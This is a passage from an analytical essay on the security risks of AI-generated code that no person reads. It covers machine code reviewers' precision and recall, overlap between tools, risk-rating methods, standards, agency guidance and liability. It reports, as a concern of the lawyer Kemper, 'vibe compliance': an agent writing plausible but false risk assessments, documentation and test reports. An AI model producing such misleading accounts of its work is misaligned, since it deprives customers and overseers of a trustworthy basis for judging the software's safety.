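If a model reviews every change, code that no human reads is still reviewed. Two measures of such a reviewer are precision, the share of its warnings that are correct, and recall, the share of real defects that it finds. Osmani reports that CodeRabbit had the best combined score in an independent benchmark in early 2026, with the highest recall of any tool and a precision of around 49%, so about half of its warnings were wrong by the benchmark's standard. In another benchmark, a rival tool, Greptile, caught 82% of the bugs and CodeRabbit caught 44%, but Greptile also raised more false alarms.

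Anthropic says its engineers mark fewer than 1% of its review tool's findings as incorrect. This isn't comparable with CodeRabbit's 49%, because a busy engineer may ignore a doubtful warning without marking it. Anthropic also says the tool raised the share of its pull requests that get a substantive review from 16% to 54%. Before that, the other 84% got a glance at best, so even a machine reviewer with many faults could be an improvement.

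In the most informative test Osmani describes, an engineer ran four review tools on 146 real pull requests. The tools flagged 617 different places in the code. Of these places, 93.4% were flagged by only one tool, and none by all four. Osmani sensibly sees this as a reason to use two tools that work differently.

The result also suggests that the tools may be missing many defects. Suppose one reviewer finds 20 real defects in a program, and a second, working independently, also finds 20, but only two are the same. The second reviewer has found a tenth of the defects the first one found. If it also found a tenth of all the defects, the program has about 200, of which the two reviewers together have found 38. Biologists use much the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake.

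This calculation doesn't apply directly to the four tools, because they specialise in different problems and some of their findings were probably false alarms, which two tools will rarely share. But their findings overlap so little that there is no reason to think they have found nearly everything.

Models can also find vulnerabilities in established software that people and tests have missed. As early as 2024, Google's Big Sleep agent searched the very widely used database SQLite and found an unknown memory flaw that fuzzing had missed. But successes like this don't show what share of flaws a model catches, any more than counts of human review comments do for people. Estimating that share also requires knowing about the flaws that were missed.

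### Whether a second model has the same blind spots

The small overlap between the tools shows only that they report different things. They could still share blind spots, because the overlap doesn't measure flaws that all of them miss. Osmani expects models from the same family to agree confidently in the same wrong places when one writes the code, another reviews it and a third judges the result. The evidence on correlated errors makes that plausible, though it doesn't come from code review.

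How much a second look helps probably depends on the kind of mistake. The agent that wrote the spending reports received the user's identity and never used it. A fresh copy of the same model, asked who can read whose data, would have a fair chance of noticing, because the question points it to something the first copy hadn't considered. But a second copy is much less likely to notice a misread rule, such as the 30-day limit on returns.

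Osmani also writes that models rarely detect unwritten requirements, and he doesn't expect this to change soon. That seems too pessimistic about common requirements like ownership checks, but it's more convincing for rules specific to one business.

### Whether machine review can replace understanding

A person who doesn't understand the program can often still check a model's warning. If the warning is that Bert can open Anna's report, anyone in the shop can log in as Bert and try it. But if the model finds no problems, there is nothing to try, and judging that result requires enough of the program theory to know what the model should have looked for.

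Some claims in a model's explanation of the code are easier to test than others. Someone can test whether the page blocks strangers, but it is harder to test whether anything else depends on the ownership check. If Spinellis is right about fluency, a clear explanation may also make people think they understand the code better than they do.

Finding defects also doesn't spread knowledge through a team. Suppose a machine reviewer detects the missing ownership check and the coding agent adds it. This fixes the page, but nobody on the team has learned that the flaw existed or that other pages might have it. Machine review can therefore make failures less likely without making the team better at containing them.

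Teams can use the same tools to get some of the knowledge back. Osmani suggests that agents record what they were trying to do and which options they rejected, and attach this to the pull request. Beck uses CodeRabbit's summaries and diagrams to keep track of what his agent has changed, although he would rather work with another person (CodeRabbit sponsors his newsletter). Osmani has two agents sort incoming changes by risk and reads the risky ones carefully himself. This seems a better use of limited attention than approving everything after a glance, provided that the agents recognise which changes are risky, including those that look routine, as the spending reports did.

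### Attackers have the same readers

Attackers can use these models too, which makes unread code more dangerous in one respect. Many flaws have stayed hidden because nobody had time to look for them. If looking takes little time, an attacker could use a model to examine a company's software more thoroughly than anyone at the company has.

The same development makes human reading less adequate as a defense. In the experiments, people who weren't thinking about security missed most of the less familiar flaws, and no one can read thousands of files overnight. Companies will need machine reviewers of their own and will have to rerun them on old code whenever better models appear. A team that relies only on human reading would be worse off than one that never reads its code but constantly searches it with several good models.

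Whether attackers or defenders gain more depends partly on access. Both can read open-source code. The invoice shop's code is private, so the shop can give its model the source, the specification and the access rules, while an attacker's model has to work from outside. But an attacker needs only one exploitable flaw, while the shop has to deal with every warning. At 49% precision, 200 warnings would include about 100 false alarms. An agent can filter out many of these by trying to reproduce each problem in a test copy of the shop.

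If attackers and defenders both find flaws faster, companies will also have less time to repair them before an attacker's model finds them. An agent may manage a quick repair alone, but if its first attempt breaks something else, the company will be much better off with someone who understands the program.

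## Whether lack of understanding counts as a security factor

Lack of understanding is a security factor if having someone who understands a program makes attacks less likely to succeed or quicker to stop. Security teams have methods for breaking a risk into factors. These methods show where understanding would matter and what information would be needed to estimate its effect.

### How security teams break down a risk

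OWASP publishes a Risk Rating Methodology for flaws that a tester has identified. The tester scores a flaw's likelihood on eight scales from 0 to 9. Four scales cover the attackers' skill, their motive, the access they need and how many of them there are. The other four cover how easy the flaw is to find, how easy it is to exploit, how widely known it is, and whether anybody would notice an attack. The average of the eight scores is the overall likelihood, which is low below 3, medium from 3 to below 6, and high from 6 up. The tester scores impact in a similar way, based on technical harm, such as leaked data, and business harm, such as lost money. A table then combines likelihood and impact into an overall severity.

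For the flaw that let Bert read Anna's spending report, the scores might be 3, 4, 7 and 6 for the attackers and 7, 5, 4 and 8 for the flaw. The 8 means the shop logs requests but nobody looks at the logs. The average is 5.5, which is medium.

OWASP lets testers add their own factors. Suppose the shop adds a ninth, scored 1 if several people can explain the code and 9 if nobody can. The likelihood is then between 5.0 and 5.9, so it stays medium. The shop could give the new factor more weight. OWASP suggests tuning the model until its results match the ratings of a team of experts, but experts disagree about this factor.

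OWASP's method also starts from a flaw someone has already identified, while lack of understanding matters most for flaws nobody has found. OWASP points readers to more mature methods.

Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) suits the question better because it measures risk in events per year and money instead of scores. The Open Group's *Risk Taxonomy (O-RT)*, the standard for FAIR's terms, defines risk as the "probable frequency and probable magnitude of future loss". The frequency is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds. If attackers try the shop 200 times a year and 1% of attempts succeed, the shop has two incidents a year. The chance of success depends on the attackers' capability relative to the strength of the defences.

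The magnitude is the money lost in each incident, including lost sales, response costs, fines and damage to the company's reputation. It depends on how soon the company detects the incident and how well it contains the damage, removes the attacker and recovers.

Lack of understanding could matter at several of these points. A team may introduce or miss more flaws, so that 2% of attempts succeed instead of 1%. The team may also take longer to notice an attack, because nobody knows how the program normally behaves, and longer to contain it.

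A shop that doesn't understand its code may also be worse at threat modelling, working out in advance who might attack a system and how. An engineer who doesn't know that the limit on password guesses relies on the server's clock won't list clock manipulation as a threat, so the shop would underestimate its risk.

The Open Group assumes that the factors are independent. That assumption fits poorly here, because the same lack of understanding could both cause more incidents and make each one last longer.

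### A calculation with invented figures

All the amounts in this calculation are invented. The shop has two incidents a year, each takes 10 hours to contain, and each hour costs $20,000.

| | Incidents a year | Hours to contain | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that people understand | 2 | 10 | $400,000 |
| Unread code, same number of incidents | 2 | 30 | $1,200,000 |
| Unread code, better testing | 1 | 30 | $600,000 |

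In the second row, containment takes three times as long because nobody knows the code. In the third, the shop has used the time it saved by not reading code to improve its tests, which halves the number of incidents, but it still loses $200,000 a year more than it did with code that people understood.

If containment takes k times as long and the number of incidents falls by a factor of f, the loss is multiplied by k/f, so the shop breaks even when f equals k. For example, if containment time triples, the shop breaks even when incidents fall to a third of their previous rate, or two every three years.

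This assumes that the loss grows steadily with time. Suppose each incident also has a fixed cost of $200,000 for lawyers and letters to customers. An incident then costs $400,000 if it takes 10 hours to contain and $800,000 if it takes 30, so halving the number of incidents is enough to break even. Containment time hardly matters for a leak in which an attacker copies everything in the first few minutes, but it matters much more when customers can't check out.

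A company can also contain an incident without repairing the code. If the shop can switch off the faulty feature after one hour, and losing the feature costs only $1,000 an hour, a 30-hour incident costs $49,000 instead of $600,000. That is less than the $200,000 for a 10-hour incident in well-understood code that can't be switched off. For some companies, a good off switch may be worth more than understanding the code. The switch helps only if somebody can tell which feature to turn off and the business can do without that feature for a day.

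An average can hide rare, very long incidents. The 30-hour average could come from incidents that all take about 30 hours, or from nine that take 10 hours and one that takes 210. At one incident a year, a shop with the second pattern would most likely have several 10-hour incidents before the long one and conclude that not reading the code had made no difference. The Open Group says that losses from information systems typically follow the second pattern, with many small losses and a remote chance of a very large one.

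The calculation also leaves out the salaries the shop saves by not reading code. If it saves more than $200,000 a year, the third row is the better deal for the shop. It may not be better for the customers, because FAIR measures loss to the company that owns the system. Harm to Anna counts only if it causes the shop a loss, for example when Anna sues or shops elsewhere. The Open Group also doesn't count an attack as a loss event until somebody detects it. A shop that understands its code too poorly to notice a leak would therefore have a lower calculated loss than one that finds the leak and pays for it.

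### Which of the inputs are known

A company can estimate what an hour of downtime costs from its own sales. The other inputs are much less certain.

Nobody has compared the number of incidents in read and unread code. The closest evidence is a count by Georgia Tech researchers of publicly listed vulnerabilities they could trace to AI-generated code. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Security Leaders Can Safeguard Against Vibe Coding Security Risks* reports six in January 2026, 15 in February and at least 35 in March. The count could have risen because the code got worse, there was more of it, or the researchers got better at tracing it. These vulnerabilities also may not have led to incidents, and people may have read some of the code.

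The amount of code matters as well. According to ITPro's *NCSC warns vibe coding poses a major risk to businesses*, research by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) found that the number of defects per line has stayed roughly constant, while the amount of source code in systems doubles every 42 months on average. If that holds for the shop, its number of defects doubles too, and tests that halve the rate of incidents per line only return the total number of incidents to its original level.

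No one seems to have published measurements of containment time for unread code. TechTarget's *Vibe slop in coding* says systems no one fully understands slow down incident response, but gives no times. The threefold increase in the example is close to the slowdown Oertel and colleagues measured when people searched unfamiliar code, but the programs in that study were very short. If an agent searches the logs, the factor might be close to 1 for familiar faults and far above 3 for the rare fault the agent can't diagnose.

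There are also no measurements of how much slower detection becomes or how many threats a team overlooks. So a company can use the calculation to work out what it would need to find out, but not whether unread code costs it money.

### Three ways of being comparable

Lack of understanding could be comparable to known security factors in kind, in size, or in how companies should treat it.

The easiest claim to defend is that lack of understanding is the same kind of thing as other security factors. The Open Group defines a control as "any person, policy, process, or technology" that can make losses rarer or smaller. An engineer who can find the missing ownership check in ten minutes is a control, so a company that no longer has such an engineer has lost a control. But the definition is broad enough to include a well-rested night shift, so meeting it doesn't show that a factor is important.

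Lack of understanding resembles a night shift with nobody on call more than it resembles an unpatched server. Security teams would recognise the unstaffed shift as a weakness, even though an attacker can't exploit it directly, as they could a shared password or an unpatched flaw. Likewise, unread code gives an attacker nothing to use unless it contains a flaw. Lack of understanding might also attract attackers if they hear about it. According to The Open Group, attackers weigh the effort they expect against the reward, so a founder who announces that he didn't write any of the code may lead them to expect an easy target. It is unclear whether attackers really choose targets this way.

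Comparing the sizes of these risks is much harder. An unpatched dependency is a library with an available fix that the company hasn't installed. The flaw usually has a public number and a severity score, a scanner can find it in minutes, and attackers may already have a program that exploits it. None of this applies to the shop's missing ownership check. If attackers are already using the library's flaw, it is probably the more urgent problem. But installing the new version removes that flaw, while the lack of understanding remains and may make the update riskier, because nobody knows what else in the program depends on the old version.

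Unpatched flaws are also so common that most can't be leading to disasters. *The VibeSec Reckoning*, an article on Martin Fowler's website about software development, cites a 2026 report that found high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in 78% of codebases. The report is by Black Duck, which sells tools for checking open-source components. OWASP warned in its notes to *Top 10-2017 Details About Risk Factors* (2017) that even a severe weakness may pose little risk if nobody is in a position to attack it. So "as bad as an unpatched dependency" could describe almost any level of risk.

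Reliance on one key person is a closer match because it also concerns who knows what. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an incident takes 10 hours to resolve if the one engineer who knows the payment code is available and 30 if she is not. If she is available nine times out of ten, the average is 12 hours, compared with 30 if nobody knows the code. The lack of knowledge adds 2 hours in the first case and 20 in the second, so a company that lists its key-person risk but not its unread payment code is leaving out the larger risk.

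The real difference is probably smaller. An agent can help at any hour, doesn't leave the company, and may reduce the 30 hours considerably. Unread code often depends on a key person too. The analyst firm IBRS says in *Stop with the SaaSpocalypse Nonsense Already! Get Real About Vibe-Coding* that AI-built systems come with robust technical documentation but are still hard to maintain once the person who wrote the prompts has left. This closely resembles Naur's compiler example, although IBRS gives no data either.

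There is no agreed way to measure lack of understanding, which makes it harder in practice to manage as a security factor, but companies already manage other factors without precise measurements. OWASP based the factor scores in its 2017 list partly on statistics and partly on its team's experience.

*AI-Generated Code Is Creating a New Kind of Safety Risk* (Ries, 2026) gives a reason to treat unread code more seriously than other black boxes. A developer who uses outside code such as xz knows that somebody else wrote it, so they can clearly distinguish the code they understand from the code they take on trust. Someone who has watched an agent build an application one feature at a time can't make that distinction, and may feel that they understand all of the code. They will then skip reviews and accept deadlines that they would refuse if they knew how little they understood.

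Ries's main evidence that developers don't know they are in a black box is a METR experiment in which experienced developers believed AI tools had made them faster when they were actually 19% slower. That shows developers misjudging their speed, not their understanding. Many developers also admit in surveys that they grasp only the general intent of AI-generated code, so Ries's claim goes too far. It's more plausible that they know there is code they don't fully understand but couldn't say which files it is in.

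Some people argue that understanding won't matter once the code is good enough, just as people took aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. He replies that aspirin's side effects are well documented, and that aspirin doesn't change with every prompt or face adversaries. He thinks better models could even make matters worse, because people will check less and go longer before they meet a failure they can't diagnose. People probably will check less, but if failures also become much rarer, the total loss can still fall, as the break-even calculation shows.

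The strongest case against giving lack of understanding special treatment is that other controls can make up for it. In March 2026 the NCSC asked how "deterministic architectures", meaning fixed limits built into the surrounding system, could restrict what code can do if it turns out to be unsafe. According to Computer Weekly, the agency could imagine AI-written code that is more locked down than the most secure products of the past. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, similarly recommends giving agents only the access they need and having separate models check their code for flaws and exposed passwords.

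If the shop's database only lets Bert read his own rows, it matters little whether anyone has read the forty pages that request rows. Someone still has to understand the database's rules and know whether they match what the shop wants. Such controls reduce, perhaps greatly, the amount of code that people need to understand, but the rest matters more than before.

### What the standards ask for

Four sets of rules show how far official requirements depend on people reading or understanding code.

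Under the Secure Software Development Framework from NIST, the US standards institute, organisations should decide whether people review their code, tools analyse it, or both. They should also test the running program where appropriate. A company could follow the framework using only automated analysis and tests, as long as it acted on what they found.

PCI DSS, the security standard for companies that handle payment cards, requires custom-made software to be reviewed for vulnerabilities before release. The review can be automated, so no person has to read the code. If people do the review, they must know secure coding and must not have written the code, and management must approve the result. An AI reviewer would probably satisfy the standard, though a cautious assessor might ask whether a second copy of the model that wrote the code is independent enough.

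DO-178C, the standard for software in civil aircraft, is far more demanding. For the most critical software, developers must trace the code to its requirements, test it very thoroughly, and have someone other than its developer verify much of the work. A tool may replace a human check, but if nobody verifies its output, the developers must first qualify it by showing that it works reliably. This is feasible for a tool with a narrow, fixed task, but would be very hard for a language model whose output varies from one run to the next.

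According to Kemper (2025), in *When the Vibes Are Off*, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of software-based products to assess the risks of their product, design it to be secure, document how they built it, and provide security updates for at least five years. Kemper, a lawyer at Germany's National Institute for Public Administration, finds that rules on risk assessment don't forbid automated assessments or require a person to think through the risks.

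None of the four has a general rule that somebody must be able to explain the whole program, but some of their duties are hard to fulfil if nobody can. A manufacturer that has to fix flaws for five years is assuming that its staff or some model will understand the code in year five.

### What the cyber agencies advise

National agencies have been more direct about AI-written code. In *Managing security risks in vibe coding (ITSM.60.043)* (October 2026), the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security tells users that "you remain responsible for directing the work and validating the results". It adds that production-ready code still requires technical expertise. The amount of review, testing and approval should depend on the risk, so an internal prototype without sensitive data needs less than a login tool that handles secrets or a system that supports critical infrastructure.

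The duty is to validate results, and tests could do much of that. But the guidance also says that vibe coding still needs active human review and approval, and it warns that a model's agreement with its user doesn't prove that the code is secure. StrongDM's ban on human code review would be hard to reconcile with this advice, especially for access-control software.

The NCSC takes a somewhat different view. In March 2026 it published a blog post which, according to ITPro, said that AI-generated code currently presents "intolerable risks" for many organisations. On the same day the agency's head, Richard Horne, told a security conference that replacing "consistently vulnerable" manually written software was also a huge opportunity. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *RSA Conference*, he said that software no human has reviewed could spread vulnerabilities, but that well-trained tools that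 write secure code could transform security.

The British agency also discusses having AI write documentation and test cases, run fuzzing and keep threat models up to date. This would give AI a much larger role than the Canadian guidance does. Both agencies consider the current risk serious, but the British one seems more willing to accept that better tools and tighter limits could replace much of the human checking.

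### Who answers for code that nobody read

Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* uses StrongDM's factory to argue that the law isn't ready for unread code, and describes three gaps.

If an access-control system fails because of an error that no human ever saw, it is unclear who is liable. The blame might lie with the engineers who designed the software factory, the company behind the model, or the company that sold the product. A vendor can truthfully tell a customer that agents wrote the code, that other agents tested it against copies of outside services, and that the satisfaction score was high enough, but the customer has no standard for judging whether that is acceptable. The contracts still disclaim responsibility in much the same words as when people wrote and reviewed the software.

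The article suggests that vendors could instead offer a warranty tied to their test results, for example one covering the scenarios tested. It says no vendor has done so because insurers have no category for such software and investors would see the warranty as an unnecessary risk. It concludes that unread code may well be better than human-written code, but that when it fails, "nobody will know why".

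The liability gap may be narrower than this suggests. If Anna's invoices leak, she can complain to the shop whether a person or a model wrote the page, and the shop can't blame the agent as it might blame a supplier. It is harder to decide whether the shop was careless. The Open Group lists reasonable care among the factors that determine the legal and reputational damage from an incident. A shop where nobody read the payment code might therefore lose more in court than one whose reviewer read it and missed the flaw, even though the same data leaked. Not reading code would then be a risk even if reading it caught nothing.

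Kemper worries more about companies that only look careful. An agent can write the risk assessment, the technical documentation and the test reports as well as the code, and all of it would look plausible even if it were false. Kemper calls this "vibe compliance". Customers can't easily tell which vendors are careful, so careful vendors may not be able to charge more for their care. Kemper does think that AI-generated assessments can help small companies without security staff, if developers examine and act on them.

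This is a good reason to distrust paperwork as evidence of understanding. But Kemper's further claim that "the only path to secure software runs through manual review" was too strong even in September 2025. Heartbleed had passed a manual review, and Big Sleep had already found its flaw in SQLite. Kemper's own reading of the rules also counts against this claim, because compliance depends on whether the product is secure, not on who checked it.

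### Code that someone must be able to explain

Most people who give practical advice on unread code would divide it by risk, and their lists overlap a good deal. *What you can't vibe code* (2026) names data storage, finance and security as areas where errors are exceptionally expensive. *Secure Vibe Coding*, a blog post, puts prototypes, internal scripts and small interface changes in a green zone, and business logic and connections to other systems in a yellow one. Its red zone contains logins, payments, cryptography, admin functions and the tools that release new versions. Agents may write code in every zone, but the review gets stricter from green to red. Jain would also have a human review every change to the database structure.

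Changes of that last kind, called migrations, belong on the list for the same reason as code that deletes data. Suppose a migration merges the accounts of customers who share an address, and the shop notices the mistake the next day. It can restore the old program in a minute, but restoring the old database would erase the orders placed since the migration. Separating the merged accounts by hand requires somebody who knows what the migration did.

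Gabriela Moreira, chief executive of Quint, which makes tools for specifying and checking designs, would divide code by how easy it is to test. In TechRadar's *'Whatever you try to fix breaks things even more'*, she says that systems are most vulnerable when many things happen at once or on several machines, because there are too many possible sequences to consider. The double charge was a fault of this type. She would accept AI-written code with less worry where good tests exist.

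Combining the two criteria makes sense. The code that calculates an order's total is financial, but the shop can check it against thousands of old orders, so it may not matter much if no human has read it. The code that decides who may see an order is harder to test, and its mistakes can't be undone, so somebody should be able to explain it. The zones also need to be based on the data the code handles, not the name of the feature, or the spending reports could end up in the green zone.

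Several sources say a named person should be accountable for the code. TechTarget's guide to vibe slop recommends a human owner for every line, and another TechTarget article warns that responsibility blurs when many developers have agents change the same code. Labels can help people keep track. SecureWorld's *Secure Vibe Coding* suggests marking pull requests that contain AI-generated code and having developers confirm that they reviewed the code and tests and, for critical features, considered the threats. But an "AI-generated" label doesn't show whether a person has read the code, and developers can tick a box without learning anything about it. During an incident, it would be more useful to have a label saying that nobody can explain the code.

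A stricter rule is that nobody may merge a change in the red zone until a person has explained it without the model's help, because the model can produce a fluent explanation for anyone. The person might say which data the change touches, what else relies on it, and how to switch it off. A colleague would then ask a question such as "What happens if Bert requests Anna's report?" The person would predict the answer, and they would check it in a test copy of the shop. If the prediction is wrong, they would postpone the merge. Having a second person explain the change some months later would also protect the shop if the first one leaves.

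The evidence for such a rule is indirect and comes mainly from memory experiments by Grinschgl and colleagues, in which people who expected a test remembered more. Nobody seems to have tested whether teams with this rule have fewer incidents or contain them sooner. People chose the zones because mistakes there do serious damage, but no study shows that having a human explain the code prevents them.

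The rule would also take ten hours a week for 30 changes, if two people each spent ten minutes on every change. A small team might accept that for payments and logins but not for everything. The effort would be wasted if an agent working alone could contain every incident just as fast.

A company can find part of the answer itself by planting a fault in a test copy of its program and timing how long the team takes to contain it, first in code that somebody can explain and then in unread code of similar size. After a few such drills with different faults and different people, it would have a rough value for k and know how far its tests have to reduce the number of incidents. The measured times would be too short for both kinds of code, because the team knows that something is wrong before it starts looking, and whoever plants the faults can choose only those they can think of.
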